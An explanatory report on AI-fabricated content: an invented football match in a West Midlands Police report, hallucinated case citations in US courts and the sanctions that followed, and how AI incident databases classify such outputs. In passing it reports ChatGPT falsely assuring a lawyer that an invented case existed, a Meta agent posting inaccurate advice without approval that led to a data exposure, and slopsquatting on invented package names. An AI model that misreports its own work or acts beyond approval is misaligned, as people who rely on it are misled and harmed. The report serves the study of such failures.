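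### How the errors got through

Some errors in the report came from police officers rather than Copilot. One was the claim that the Dutch had deployed 5,000 officers in Amsterdam. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. Guildford later described the 5,000 figure as a "professional assumption".

Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment, with officers giving too much weight to information that fitted their existing view of Maccabi's supporters. Some material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the document. The MPs also criticised the advisory group for accepting the force's evidence without challenging it enough.

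The invented match should have been easy to catch. The obvious next step for an officer who believed in it was to call the police in London and ask how the visiting supporters had behaved, which would have exposed the error. Cooke found that the force had apparently consulted only the Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recently in other European countries.

The supporters might still have been barred if the report had been accurate. Cooke accepted that the match carried a high risk, and the force had intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves". But that intelligence concerned a threat to Maccabi's supporters, while the force's evidence to the advisory group focused on the threat the supporters posed to others.

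### Two denials before the correction

Guildford's letter to MPs came 80 days after the advisory group considered the report. The delay in Philadelphia was almost the same, at 81 days, but for very different reasons. Anthropic was unaware of the tip for most of that time. West Midlands Police knew by 1 December at the latest that the match was fictitious, and at least one person there presumably knew where it had come from. The force gave a second false explanation and took another 42 days to give MPs the right answer.

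The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it, because nobody had told him about Copilot before he gave evidence on 6 January. But others in the force knew by then. MPs had asked him specifically about AI five weeks earlier, and they criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" in not finding out.

Guildford has since left the post. According to Particle.news' *West Midlands Police Halts Copilot and Unveils Operation Strive After Fan‑Ban Failings*, his temporary successor, Scott Green, suspended the use of Copilot. The suspension is understandable, but it may not prevent unauthorised use, since the committee saw evidence that staff had already been using Copilot without authorisation. Checking each claim in a report before the force shares it would catch an invented match whether a tool or an officer had produced it.

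Green also declared a critical incident, a formal status in British policing that brings closer oversight and is unrelated to computer security. Cooke had criticised the force for not declaring one when public concern was growing. Unlike a software company, a police force already has a procedure for events that threaten public trust, and this force could have used it without first deciding what kind of AI error had occurred.

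In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a member of staff. It alleges that the member of staff took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It also alleges that Guildford and the officer who led the writing of the report failed to ensure that it was accurate. The watchdog had not reached any findings, and the investigation may not lead to disciplinary proceedings.

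### How much each record suffered

The damage in Philadelphia was slight. One false entry remains among the website's tips, labeled so that staff will disregard it. Whether the tip was a security incident depends on how broadly one reads "integrity". The form accepts messages from anybody, and the model didn't change existing information or bypass any control, so "near miss" seems the better description. If the tip had entered the murder file as a witness's account, the case for calling it a loss of integrity would be much stronger.

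The police should not delete the tip now. If the murder ever comes to trial, lawyers may ask about everyone who claimed to have seen something, and an entry marked as AI-generated is easier to explain than a missing one.

The report in Birmingham did far more damage because other people used it. The advisory group relied on it when reconsidering the ban. An officer told Cooke's inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on it, and senior officers repeated some of Copilot's claims in evidence to Parliament. Correcting the original document would leave these later statements unchanged.

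Even so, the invented match was not a security incident on the ordinary reading of NIST's definition. Nobody tampered with the report. The staff responsible for writing it put in the false statement themselves. The report did involve separate security failures, both of confidentiality. The force gave it to the advisory group without removing sensitive intelligence, and somebody then leaked it to the press. Those failures would have been just as serious if everything in the report had been true.

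### Who had to put it right

In Philadelphia, Anthropic had the duty to report the mistake, since it had developed the model, set it the task and was the only party that could have discovered the mistake. Once told, the police could label the tip, but they could not reasonably have traced it themselves.

In Birmingham, the duty fell on the police force. Microsoft can try to make Copilot invent fewer facts, but it had no way of knowing that an invented fact was in a police report. The advisory group should have asked harder questions. However, it had told the force that the information needed to be "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", and it was entitled to expect the police to have checked whether a match took place.

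The force also owed a correction to others besides the MPs who eventually received one. The advisory group needed it most, before 6 November, when the group could still have changed its advice. To correct the error in time, the force would have had to know which statements came from Copilot. A note of the source beside each claim in the draft would have shown this, and would also have kept Guildford from giving Parliament two wrong answers.

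## Invented citations in court filings

An American lawyer who learns that a court filing contains a material falsehood has to correct it, whether it came from a language model, a colleague or the lawyer's own carelessness. This duty applies whether or not anyone calls the error an incident. Citing an invented court decision is not normally a security incident, because the lawyer was entitled to file the document and nobody has tampered with the court's records.

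### Six decisions that no court had issued

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted earlier decisions saying that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing, but his firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases. He turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". Judge Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca*, his 2023 ruling on the lawyers' conduct, that when Schwartz asked for "specific holdings" and then "more cases", the chatbot "complied by making them up".

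Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but hadn't looked up any of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court they couldn't find most of them. The judge couldn't find several either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies.

LoDuca asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation. On 25 April he filed excerpts that ChatGPT had generated. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges. It began as a claim over the death of George Varghese but became a claim by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Schwartz later said he then asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it replied that *Varghese* "does indeed exist". Asking the same model again is a poor check. ChatGPT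 had invented six cases, which Schwartz first admitted on 25 May, 71 days after Avianca's warning.

On 22 June Castel imposed a joint penalty of $5,000 on Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm. He also ordered them to send his ruling to Mata and to every judge falsely named as the author of an invented decision.

Judge Castel wrote that the record "now would look quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after Avianca's warning or his April orders. Because Castel raised the penalties on his own initiative, he had to find bad faith, which sloppy research alone doesn't prove. His findings against Schwartz rest on the April filing and the misleading statements that followed, so an early admission might well have spared him the penalty. It would have helped LoDuca less, because signing the March document without checking a single case was already an act of bad faith.

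In the same proceedings, the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm accidentally listed three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities. They caught the error themselves and corrected it early, and Castel called it "an innocent mistake".

### The duty of candour

Rule 3.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules covers a lawyer's duty to be honest with a court, called candour, and states adopt their own versions. New York's version, which Castel quotes, forbids a lawyer to knowingly make a false statement to a court or "fail to correct a false statement of material fact or law" that the lawyer made earlier.

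The duty to correct begins only when the lawyer knows of the error, but deliberately not looking doesn't always avoid it. Courts can treat someone as knowing that a case doesn't exist if they were aware that it very probably didn't and avoided finding out. Lawyers have a separate duty to check a document before filing it. *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, holds that whoever signs a brief must read every authority it cites.

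The American Bar Association applied its rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. According to LawNext (2024), the opinion deals with nonexistent cases, inaccurate legal analysis and misleading arguments, but mostly covers familiar topics such as competence and confidentiality. It warns lawyers against adopting AI output uncritically, and Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* lists candour among the relevant duties. The opinion is more flexible than the Ninth Circuit about how much checking is needed, which it says "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task". The stricter rule seems better for citations, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes, while the opposing side may otherwise spend hours searching for one that doesn't exist.

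The Ninth Circuit treats both invented cases and real cases that a model misdescribes as hallucinations. It suggests that misdescribed cases may do more damage in the long run because they are harder to notice. Someone who looks up a misdescribed case will find that it exists, and has to read it to discover the error. The court cites a study of queries run in 2024, in which two AI tools made for lawyers invented or misdescribed cases 17 and 33 percent of the time, though newer tools may do better.

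### Concealment and admission in 2026

The two lawyers in *LNU* made their position much worse by denying the obvious. Mike Sethi had signed an asylum brief that cited two nonexistent cases, "Eduardo v. Garland" and "Lay v. Holder". An unlicensed law graduate had written it, and no lawyer at the firm had read the cases. After his colleague William Rounds noticed the problem, Sethi told the court that the citations were "typographical errors" and offered two real cases with similar names, *Udo* and *Lai*. According to the Ninth Circuit, the real cases didn't support his points. At the hearing Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, then conceded within minutes that it was possible.

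The court fined the lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. They must also disclose any use of AI in their filings for two years, according to ABA Journal's *Attorneys' lack of candor over AI errors leads to stricter sanctions*. The judges wrote that "lesser sanctions may have been warranted" if the lawyers had admitted the AI use and apologised when they first corrected the brief. The clients had won their case seven months earlier, so the court wasn't penalising the lawyers for a bad result.

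Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, gave much the same explanation for fining Heather Hersh $2,500. Hersh's brief contained 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. She blamed "publicly available versions of the cases", but the judges searched the legal websites she named and didn't find the errors there. Elrod wrote that the court would probably have imposed less if Hersh had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming. Another court had sanctioned Hersh in 2025, so she couldn't claim the leniency judges sometimes show for a first offence.

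A Delaware case from November 2026 is the closest recent example of an admission that lowered a penalty. A magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules by filing a brief with AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third lawyer, who was local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. His smaller part in writing the brief may also have helped him.

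Admitting to AI use doesn't always spare a lawyer from sanctions. Kusmin Amarsingh, a lawyer suing Frontier Airlines on her own behalf, admitted using AI for a brief that cited several nonexistent cases. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Denver still fined her $1,000 and referred her to the disciplinary authorities in Maryland.

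Other penalties in 2026 ranged from training to removal from the case:

- A federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on AI and set up checks at her firm, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026).
- A Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the state bar over at least 46 hallucinations. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* describes him as unapologetic.
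- In Mississippi both sides of a fee dispute cited invented cases. The judge removed all four lawyers and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe.
- A New York federal judge ended a case over a lawyer's false citations and later ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.

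Oregon's Supreme Court dismissed one petition and struck a response in another case (Buckley, 2026, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*). These penalties are harder to defend when a lawyer made the mistake, because the client loses the filing and may never have seen the citations.

### What Charlotin's database counts

No U.S. government body keeps a national count of these cases. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Congress that it knew of such incidents only anecdotally. The usual source is a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It listed 1,352 cases in April 2026. By 10 October the number was 2,184, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

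The United States accounted for 1,492 of the October entries, or 68 percent. The other 692 came from dozens of other countries. People representing themselves filed the invented material in 885 of the American cases, and lawyers filed it in 587. About 20 involved only others, such as expert witnesses and judges. American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

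Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a decision if the court discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that somebody relied on hallucinated material. Accusations alone don't qualify, though Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. Most entries concern false citations, but other invented material counts too. In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer whose murder appeal contained police testimony that ChatGPT had made up, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

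The database can't show how many invented citations nobody noticed. The government's lawyers in *LNU* did not point out the two nonexistent cases, and the court learned of them only after Rounds found them while preparing for the hearing. If he hadn't, the database might never have included the case.

Nobody knows how many filings involve AI, so the entries can't be turned into a rate per filing either. The 885 entries for people without lawyers therefore don't show that these people make mistakes more often than lawyers do. In an analysis for Stanford that Willison quotes, Riana Pfefferkorn points out that many Americans can't afford a lawyer and depend on free or cheap AI tools. The rise since 2024 probably reflects a combination of more errors, more checking by opponents and judges, and more judges mentioning AI in their decisions.

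The figure of 2,184 includes warnings as well as punishments. Vaquill found a sum of money in only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000, counting both fines and orders to pay the other side's legal fees. Most of the 587 entries (466) list the tool responsible only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

### Two judges who withdrew their orders

In 2025 two federal judges issued rulings with the kinds of errors that lawyers were paying fines for. On 30 June Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix. Defence lawyers wrote to him about it on 22 July. According to Grassley's (2025) summary of their letter, the opinion attributed to the defendants statements they said they had never made, quoted passages that did not appear in the cases cited, and misstated the outcomes of some cases.

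On 20 July Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order misquoted the law, named people and organisations that weren't parties to the case and cited declarations from four people who had nothing to do with it, according to MeriTalk.

Both judges removed the rulings from public view soon after lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate had a replacement in place within three days. But their explanations at the time gave little detail and did not mention AI. Neals wrote in a footnote to his final opinion that the court had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", and Wingate called his mistakes "clerical" in his order of 1 August.

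Both judges gave a fuller account in October, after Senator Chuck Grassley had written to them. Neals (2025) disclosed that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his instructions, and that the court had published an early draft by mistake. Wingate (2025) disclosed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write a draft, which the court then published without its usual checks. He explained that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm facts, not an error in the legal reasoning.

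Wingate's letter came 93 days after his order. The judges had corrected the rulings much faster than Schwartz and LoDuca corrected anything, and neither judge denied using AI. But the Ninth Circuit now expects lawyers to explain where an error came from, and a lawyer who called invented witnesses a clerical mistake would probably not satisfy it. It seems fair to expect at least as much from a judge, whose order can suspend a law.

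Grassley also asked for both faulty rulings to go back on the docket so that the public could see the full history, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wingate refused because people without lawyers might cite the wrong version, and Neals gave the same reason for removing his. A copy marked "withdrawn, do not cite" on every page would have met both Grassley's concern and the judges'.

Both have since tightened their procedures. Neals turned his unwritten ban on generative AI into a written policy. Wingate has a second clerk review each draft, and his staff attach a printed copy of every case cited.

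### Who has to correct what, and how fast

A lawyer who finds an error in a filing has to tell the court and the opposing lawyers. This duty falls first on the lawyer who signed the filing, but it extends to colleagues on the case. Rounds hadn't signed the *LNU* brief, but the court punished him for his denials at the hearing. Mata and the misnamed judges also received letters, but only because Castel ordered them.

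The Ninth Circuit requires this "immediately" after the lawyer learns of the error. In federal trial courts, if an opponent asks for sanctions under the rule that Castel applied, the lawyer has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing.

The correction has to identify the false passage, say what is wrong with it and explain how it got there. Replacing an invented case with a real one isn't enough, because the lawyer still hasn't admitted that the first one didn't exist. Sethi tried this in another case, calling the invented citations just "errors". One of them was "Eduardo v. Garland" again, with the same volume and page number. Either the model had generated the same citation twice or somebody had copied it from an earlier brief, so a firm that finds an invented citation should search its other filings for the same one.

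The lawyer also has to deal with any argument that depended on the invented case. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon federal case, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the legal claims those cases had supported. Vaquill reports that the court called this a coverup and that the lawyers had to pay a total of $110,204.38, the largest total for American lawyers in Charlotin's data.

Sullivan & Cromwell, a large Wall Street firm, came closer to doing what the rule requires. Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports that the firm filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case on 9 April 2026 and that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, pointed out errors in it. On 18 April, Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to the judge to apologise and said that some of the errors were AI hallucinations. Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY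 To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case* (2026) reports that the firm attached a list of the mistakes and rechecked everything else it had filed in the case.

### Whether companies could follow the same rule

The rule carries over best when a company or public body has put a false statement into a fixed document for known readers. West Midlands Police and Cursor, for example, could each have retrieved the false statement and a list of the people who received it.

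It works poorly for answers that leave no such list. A search engine may show a false AI summary to people who haven't logged in, and the company can't write to them afterwards. The best it can do is remove the answer and show a correction to anyone who asks the same question. If the model runs on users' own computers, its developer may never see the answers.

In court, each side has a reason to check the other's citations. Most people who ask a chatbot a question have nobody checking the answer. A duty that begins only when the company learns of an error would therefore miss many errors, unless the company also has to search its saved chats after a credible complaint. Courts could also apply the rule that deliberately avoiding the truth counts as knowing it.

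The number of answers is another difficulty. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot gives a million answers a day and 1 percent contain an error. A duty to correct every one would mean 10,000 notices a day, most of them about trivial errors. The candour rule covers only "material" falsehoods, and a similar limit would help here. A company could be required to correct only false answers that someone has probably acted on, or could still be harmed by acting on, such as a wrong deadline for a refund.

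A company may find it harder than a lawyer to explain where a false answer came from. Sethi could ask his staff whether they had used AI, but Google hasn't been able to establish why Gemini gave out Fernando's phone number. A company needn't wait for an explanation before issuing a correction. The Ninth Circuit wrote that candour "requires admissions of uncertainty" as much as disclosure of known facts, so a company could say that its chatbot gave a false answer and that it doesn't yet know why.

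A company may also have more to lose than a lawyer by admitting an error. A lawyer who confesses early to the judge may get a smaller penalty, but a company that tells 200 customers about a false answer may give each of them evidence for a claim. If regulators want companies to correct the record quickly, they could copy the 21-day grace period and waive or reduce fines for those that do. Customers who had already lost money would still need compensation.

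## How incident databases and taxonomies classify fabricated outputs

Charlotin's database covers only fabricated outputs that end up in court decisions. Three public collections cover AI failures of every kind: the Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies). The same fabricated answer would not qualify for all three, and those that included it might file it under privacy, misinformation or software security.

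### Three definitions of an incident

The AIID records "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system played a part. Because the harm need only be alleged, editors don't have to establish that an accusation is true, but they do need an event. By 2022 the review queue had built up a backlog of reports about risks that had not yet led to an event. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, proposed a separate category for them, the "issue".

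The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the tests that editors now apply. An AI system is implicated if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. A near harm counts only if something outside the system prevented the damage. If a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is an incident, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. By this rule, a near-harm incident occurred when the coding agent recommended a malicious package and the Softjourn engineer declined to install it. If the agent had checked the package and withdrawn its recommendation, the case probably wouldn't have counted.

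Under the guide, a wrong answer that nobody relies on is usually an issue or a product error, so an invented password that opens nothing and that nobody uses would not be an incident.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* counts an event as an incident only if it has led to a listed harm. The list covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It also covers violations of human rights and of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms is a hazard.

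AIAAIC's definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers only sudden events that become public. The event must amount to a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and must have caused harm or had the potential to. A false answer that a company deals with in secret therefore doesn't qualify until somebody reveals it.

The main disagreement is over near misses. Suppose a fraudster uses a cloned voice to persuade a customer to transfer money, but a bank employee stops the transfer. The AIID would call this an incident, and the OECD would call it a hazard. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) noted that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, and its own working definition includes near misses.

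### How people and language models write the records

Volunteers send the AI Incident Database (AIID) news articles, court filings and social media posts, and human editors turn them into incident records. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,866 submissions, of which 123 named contributors sent 4,932 (84 percent). Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the database partly reflects what a fairly small group of people reads.

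The OECD's monitor uses language models to classify news from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Since November 2024, a small model has discarded groups that seem unrelated to AI incidents, and a larger one has labelled the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label each article separately, and the group gets the most common label. Another model writes the title and summary from three articles in prominent outlets. The OECD says it doesn't independently verify the articles.

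This process can blur the OECD's distinction between incidents and hazards. The front page of its monitor, *AIM*, listed a study from November 2026 in which chatbots recommended fake or risky shopping websites. Perplexity did so most often, at 15 percent, followed by ChatGPT at 8 percent and Gemini at 4 percent. The monitor classed this as an incident on the grounds that harm was already occurring, but its summary describes only exposure to "potential fraud". Unless the study found shoppers who had lost money, the case looks like a hazard.

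*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports that AIAAIC is curated by hand. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, which often appears alongside these three, uses language models to classify the AIID's incidents and collects none of its own.

### Two entries for the Meta exposure

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD describe the exposure at Meta differently. The AIID entry says that the agent posted inaccurate advice without approval, that an employee reportedly followed it, and that this allegedly exposed the data. The OECD monitor's AI-written summary says that the agent "autonomously provided inaccurate advice and acted without approval" and that this led to the exposure. It doesn't mention an employee following the advice.

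The phrase "acted without approval" is defensible, because posting on a forum is an action. But anyone who read only the summary would probably think the agent changed the access permissions itself. Meta says the agent only replied, and that a person changed the permissions.

The monitor's explanation of its label has further problems. It refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", although Meta only compared its own agent to OpenClaw. It also mentions agents that attacked company systems and stole data, apparently because the source article covered several cases. The label "incident" is still reasonable, since private data was exposed to people without permission to see it. But an AI system appears to have introduced an error into the OECD's description, and a researcher who used these texts to count data thefts by agents could wrongly include Meta.

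The AIID's entry is more careful but not much better supported. It relies on one news report, from The Verge, and names one editor. It also uses the date of the news as the incident date, which the guide allows only as a last resort.

### Cause, harm and attack technique

Some taxonomies sort the events in a database by cause. Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF), one of several that the AIID hosts, records the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical fault that made it fail. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", which suits fabricated answers because outsiders can seldom establish the fault. MIT's causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the result was intentional and whether it came before or after deployment. In this taxonomy, a typical confabulation is an unintentional error by an AI after deployment.

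Other taxonomies classify incidents by harm. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the four elements required by the taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET): somebody or something harmed, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. The taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. These categories don't depend on whether the AI's answer was false, so an invented refund rule and a correct but badly timed stock tip could both be classified as financial loss.

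MIT's domain taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Sidhu and colleagues group it with the harm taxonomies, but some of its subdomains describe things other than harms, and a single fabricated answer can fit four of them at once. According to the AI Incident Database's page on the MIT scheme, subdomain 3.1 is false or misleading information, which describes an output. Lack of capability or robustness (7.3) describes a weakness in the system, overreliance (5.1) describes what users do, and compromise of privacy (2.1) describes a harm.

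MITRE ATLAS sorts by attack technique. Krawczyk and colleagues describe it as the AI counterpart of MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer systems. Huwyler (2025) points out in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* that ATLAS largely leaves out failures that involve no attacker. An ordinary confabulation therefore has no obvious place in it. Slopsquatting is a better fit because an attacker deliberately registers the invented name.

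The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) has separate domains for security, ethics and performance. It puts information leaks under security and "generative misinformation" under ethics. If a model outputs a password, a team would therefore have to find out whether it was leaked or made up before choosing a domain.

### Three cases under eight schemes

The table below classifies the Meta exposure, Air Canada's false fare rule and the invented package react-codeshift. The AIID and OECD labels for the Meta exposure come from those databases. The other labels are based on each scheme's published definitions and are open to argument.

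| Scheme | Meta's exposed data | Air Canada's fare rule | react-codeshift |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident | Incident | Issue, then arguably a near-harm incident |
| OECD | Incident | Incident, if the chatbot counts as AI | Hazard |
| AIAAIC | Incident | Incident | Doubtful |
| GMF (technical fault) | Unknown | Potentially a wrong scripted reply | Potentially a blend of two real names |
| MIT causal (main cause) | AI or human | AI or human | AI |
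| CSET (harm) | Intangible, occurred | Financial loss, occurred | May yet occur |
| MIT domain (best single label) | 2.1 Privacy | 3.1 False information | 2.2 Security vulnerabilities |
| MITRE ATLAS | No attacker | No attacker | Fits if an attacker registers the name |

For Meta, the difficulty is who caused the exposure. The AIID's test is easy to meet, because the employee presumably wouldn't have made the change without the agent's advice, and the AI doesn't have to be the only cause. MIT's causal taxonomy asks for the main cause, and there are reasonable arguments for both the agent that gave the advice and the employee who followed it. The domain label is a compromise too. The exposure is the best-documented part of the event, which favours 2.1, but anyone searching the database for false outputs would then miss it. Under 3.1, it would be missing from a search for privacy failures.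 (The technical fault is unknown because Meta hasn't released the agent's reply.)

Air Canada's chatbot probably matched keywords to prewritten replies. That may not make it an AI system under the OECD's definition, which requires a system to infer from its input how to generate outputs. The AIID's guide is broader. It includes natural-language understanding and treats rules, databases and staff as possible parts of the system. If someone at the airline wrote the wrong reply, the main cause is better classified as human. In any case, the customer, Moffatt, lost money, which should count as harm to property under the OECD's list.

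The databases classify react-codeshift differently because they treat near misses differently. While the name was unregistered, the AIID would have classified the case only as an issue. Once agents apparently began installing Eriksen's harmless package, the AIID's rule about outside intervention arguably applied, because he had registered the name before a criminal could. However, an AIID editor should be able to say what happened and to whom, and download counts don't identify anyone. Under the OECD's definitions, the case remained a hazard throughout. AIAAIC's definition includes potential harm but requires a sudden disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and the empty package caused none of these.

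MIT's subdomain 2.2 suits react-codeshift because it explicitly covers weaknesses in software development tools. A classifier who looked only at the model's answer could just as well choose 3.1. CSET's scheme avoids this choice but would lose information by grouping the package with any other harm that hasn't happened yet.

### How many fabricated outputs the databases contain

By November 2026, the MIT tracker covered 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The OECD's monitor listed about 19,000 incidents and hazards in mid-November. In October, *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) put AIAAIC's total at more than 2,200. These totals don't show how many entries involve a fabricated output.

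The most direct estimate comes from Huwyler, who classified 133 AIID incidents from 30 May to 17 November 2025. He put 36 of them, or 27 percent, under "unreliable outputs" and 81, or 61 percent, under misuse, such as deepfakes. The "unreliable outputs" category also includes faulty logic, bad summaries and unsafe content, so the 27 percent is not a rate of fabrication. It is also not a rate of security incidents. The paper describes its sample inconsistently. Its methods section gives the period as 2019 to 2025 and lists bias as one of the most common failures, but its results section reports few cases of bias.

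The figure is lower under the MIT labels. In an older set of 988 incidents on the AIID's website, 105 (11 percent) were labeled false or misleading information. Another 253 (26 percent) were labeled lack of capability or robustness, and some of those could easily be fabricated answers that the classifier labeled by cause. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* reports that the share of false information has risen every year since 2022, while the share for lack of capability has fallen since 2021. The rise may be real, since chatbots have spread in that time, but it may also come partly from a change in how the classifier divides similar cases between the two labels.

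The reliability of the labels is uncertain. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared how two experts and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. The experts' agreement on the severity of harm scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Several models agreed with the experts' final joint labels at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other, though for severity that is a low standard. The team then improved its instructions using the same ten incidents, so the improved scores probably overstate how well the models perform. It plans to test future versions on separate incidents.

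Every expert and model also had to choose just one domain for each incident. The team suggests that future versions could score the relevance of all seven domains. A case like Meta's could then score highly for both privacy and misinformation.

The AIID's quarterly summaries spread fabricated outputs across several categories. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July into ten broad groups. Invented citations, including those in *LNU v. Blanche* and the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, are among 19 "formal-record credibility failures". The Meta exposure is under agents and cybersecurity, and Gemini and Grok's false identification of a genuine photograph is under political influence. To count fabrications, a reader would have to go through all ten groups.

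OWASP's incident data, in which misinformation ranked near the top, have a different bias. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports that 6,297 of the 6,639 incidents came from databases of software flaws and only 342 from AIAAIC. Three language models voted on each incident's category, with "out of scope" as an option. According to the analysis, its counts of harms to people rest on weaker measurement than its counts of security flaws. This probably applies to misinformation, since a database of software flaws isn't designed to record cases where people believed a false answer.

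### What press coverage leaves out

Most entries in the AIID and the OECD's monitor begin as news stories. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel with six stages. Somebody must detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit its definition.

The losses multiply from stage to stage. Suppose, for illustration, that a case in which an invented password causes trouble inside a company has an even chance of passing each of the six stages. Only one in 64 such cases would reach a database. If a case in which a chatbot gives a shocking answer to a member of the public had a 90 percent chance at each stage, 53 percent of those cases would get through. The public cases would then appear in the database 34 times as often as the company ones, even if both were equally common.

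Charlotin's database contains 2,184 court decisions, more than all the incidents in the AIID, which covers every kind of AI harm. The comparison gives an idea of how much is missing from the AIID. Courts publish what lawyers did wrong, but nobody publishes similar records for helpdesks.

A rising count is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If reports of invented refund rules doubled in a year, chatbots might have become less accurate, twice as many shops might have installed one, or a famous lawsuit might have prompted journalists to look for more cases. Editors' interests also affect the count. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added between May and July concern Kosovo, because Atherton had decided to work through older local reporting there.

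Mengesha and colleagues propose starting with a precise question that specifies the people at risk, what exposes them, the harm to count and the period. For Air Canada, the question might be "Among customers who ask the chatbot about refunds, how many lose money by following a false answer each year?" The analyst then separately estimates how many customers were exposed and how many were harmed, and declines to answer if the data are too poor. This is clearly better than counting news stories, but for most fabricated answers the data would have to come from companies' saved chats. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems, while the public databases contain only what people publish or volunteer.

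### One failure, many victims

If a chatbot gives the same false refund rule to 200 customers, that could count as one incident, 200 incidents, or one for each customer who lost money. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases among the field's open problems.

The AIID calls a repeat a "variant" if it involves the same system and substantially similar causes and harms. It lists variants under the first incident and accepts them even if nobody has reported them elsewhere. The OECD's monitor can count one incident more than once, because it adds articles to an event for only four days and later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A case like Moffatt's, which lawyers were still discussing years after the tribunal's decision, could produce several entries.

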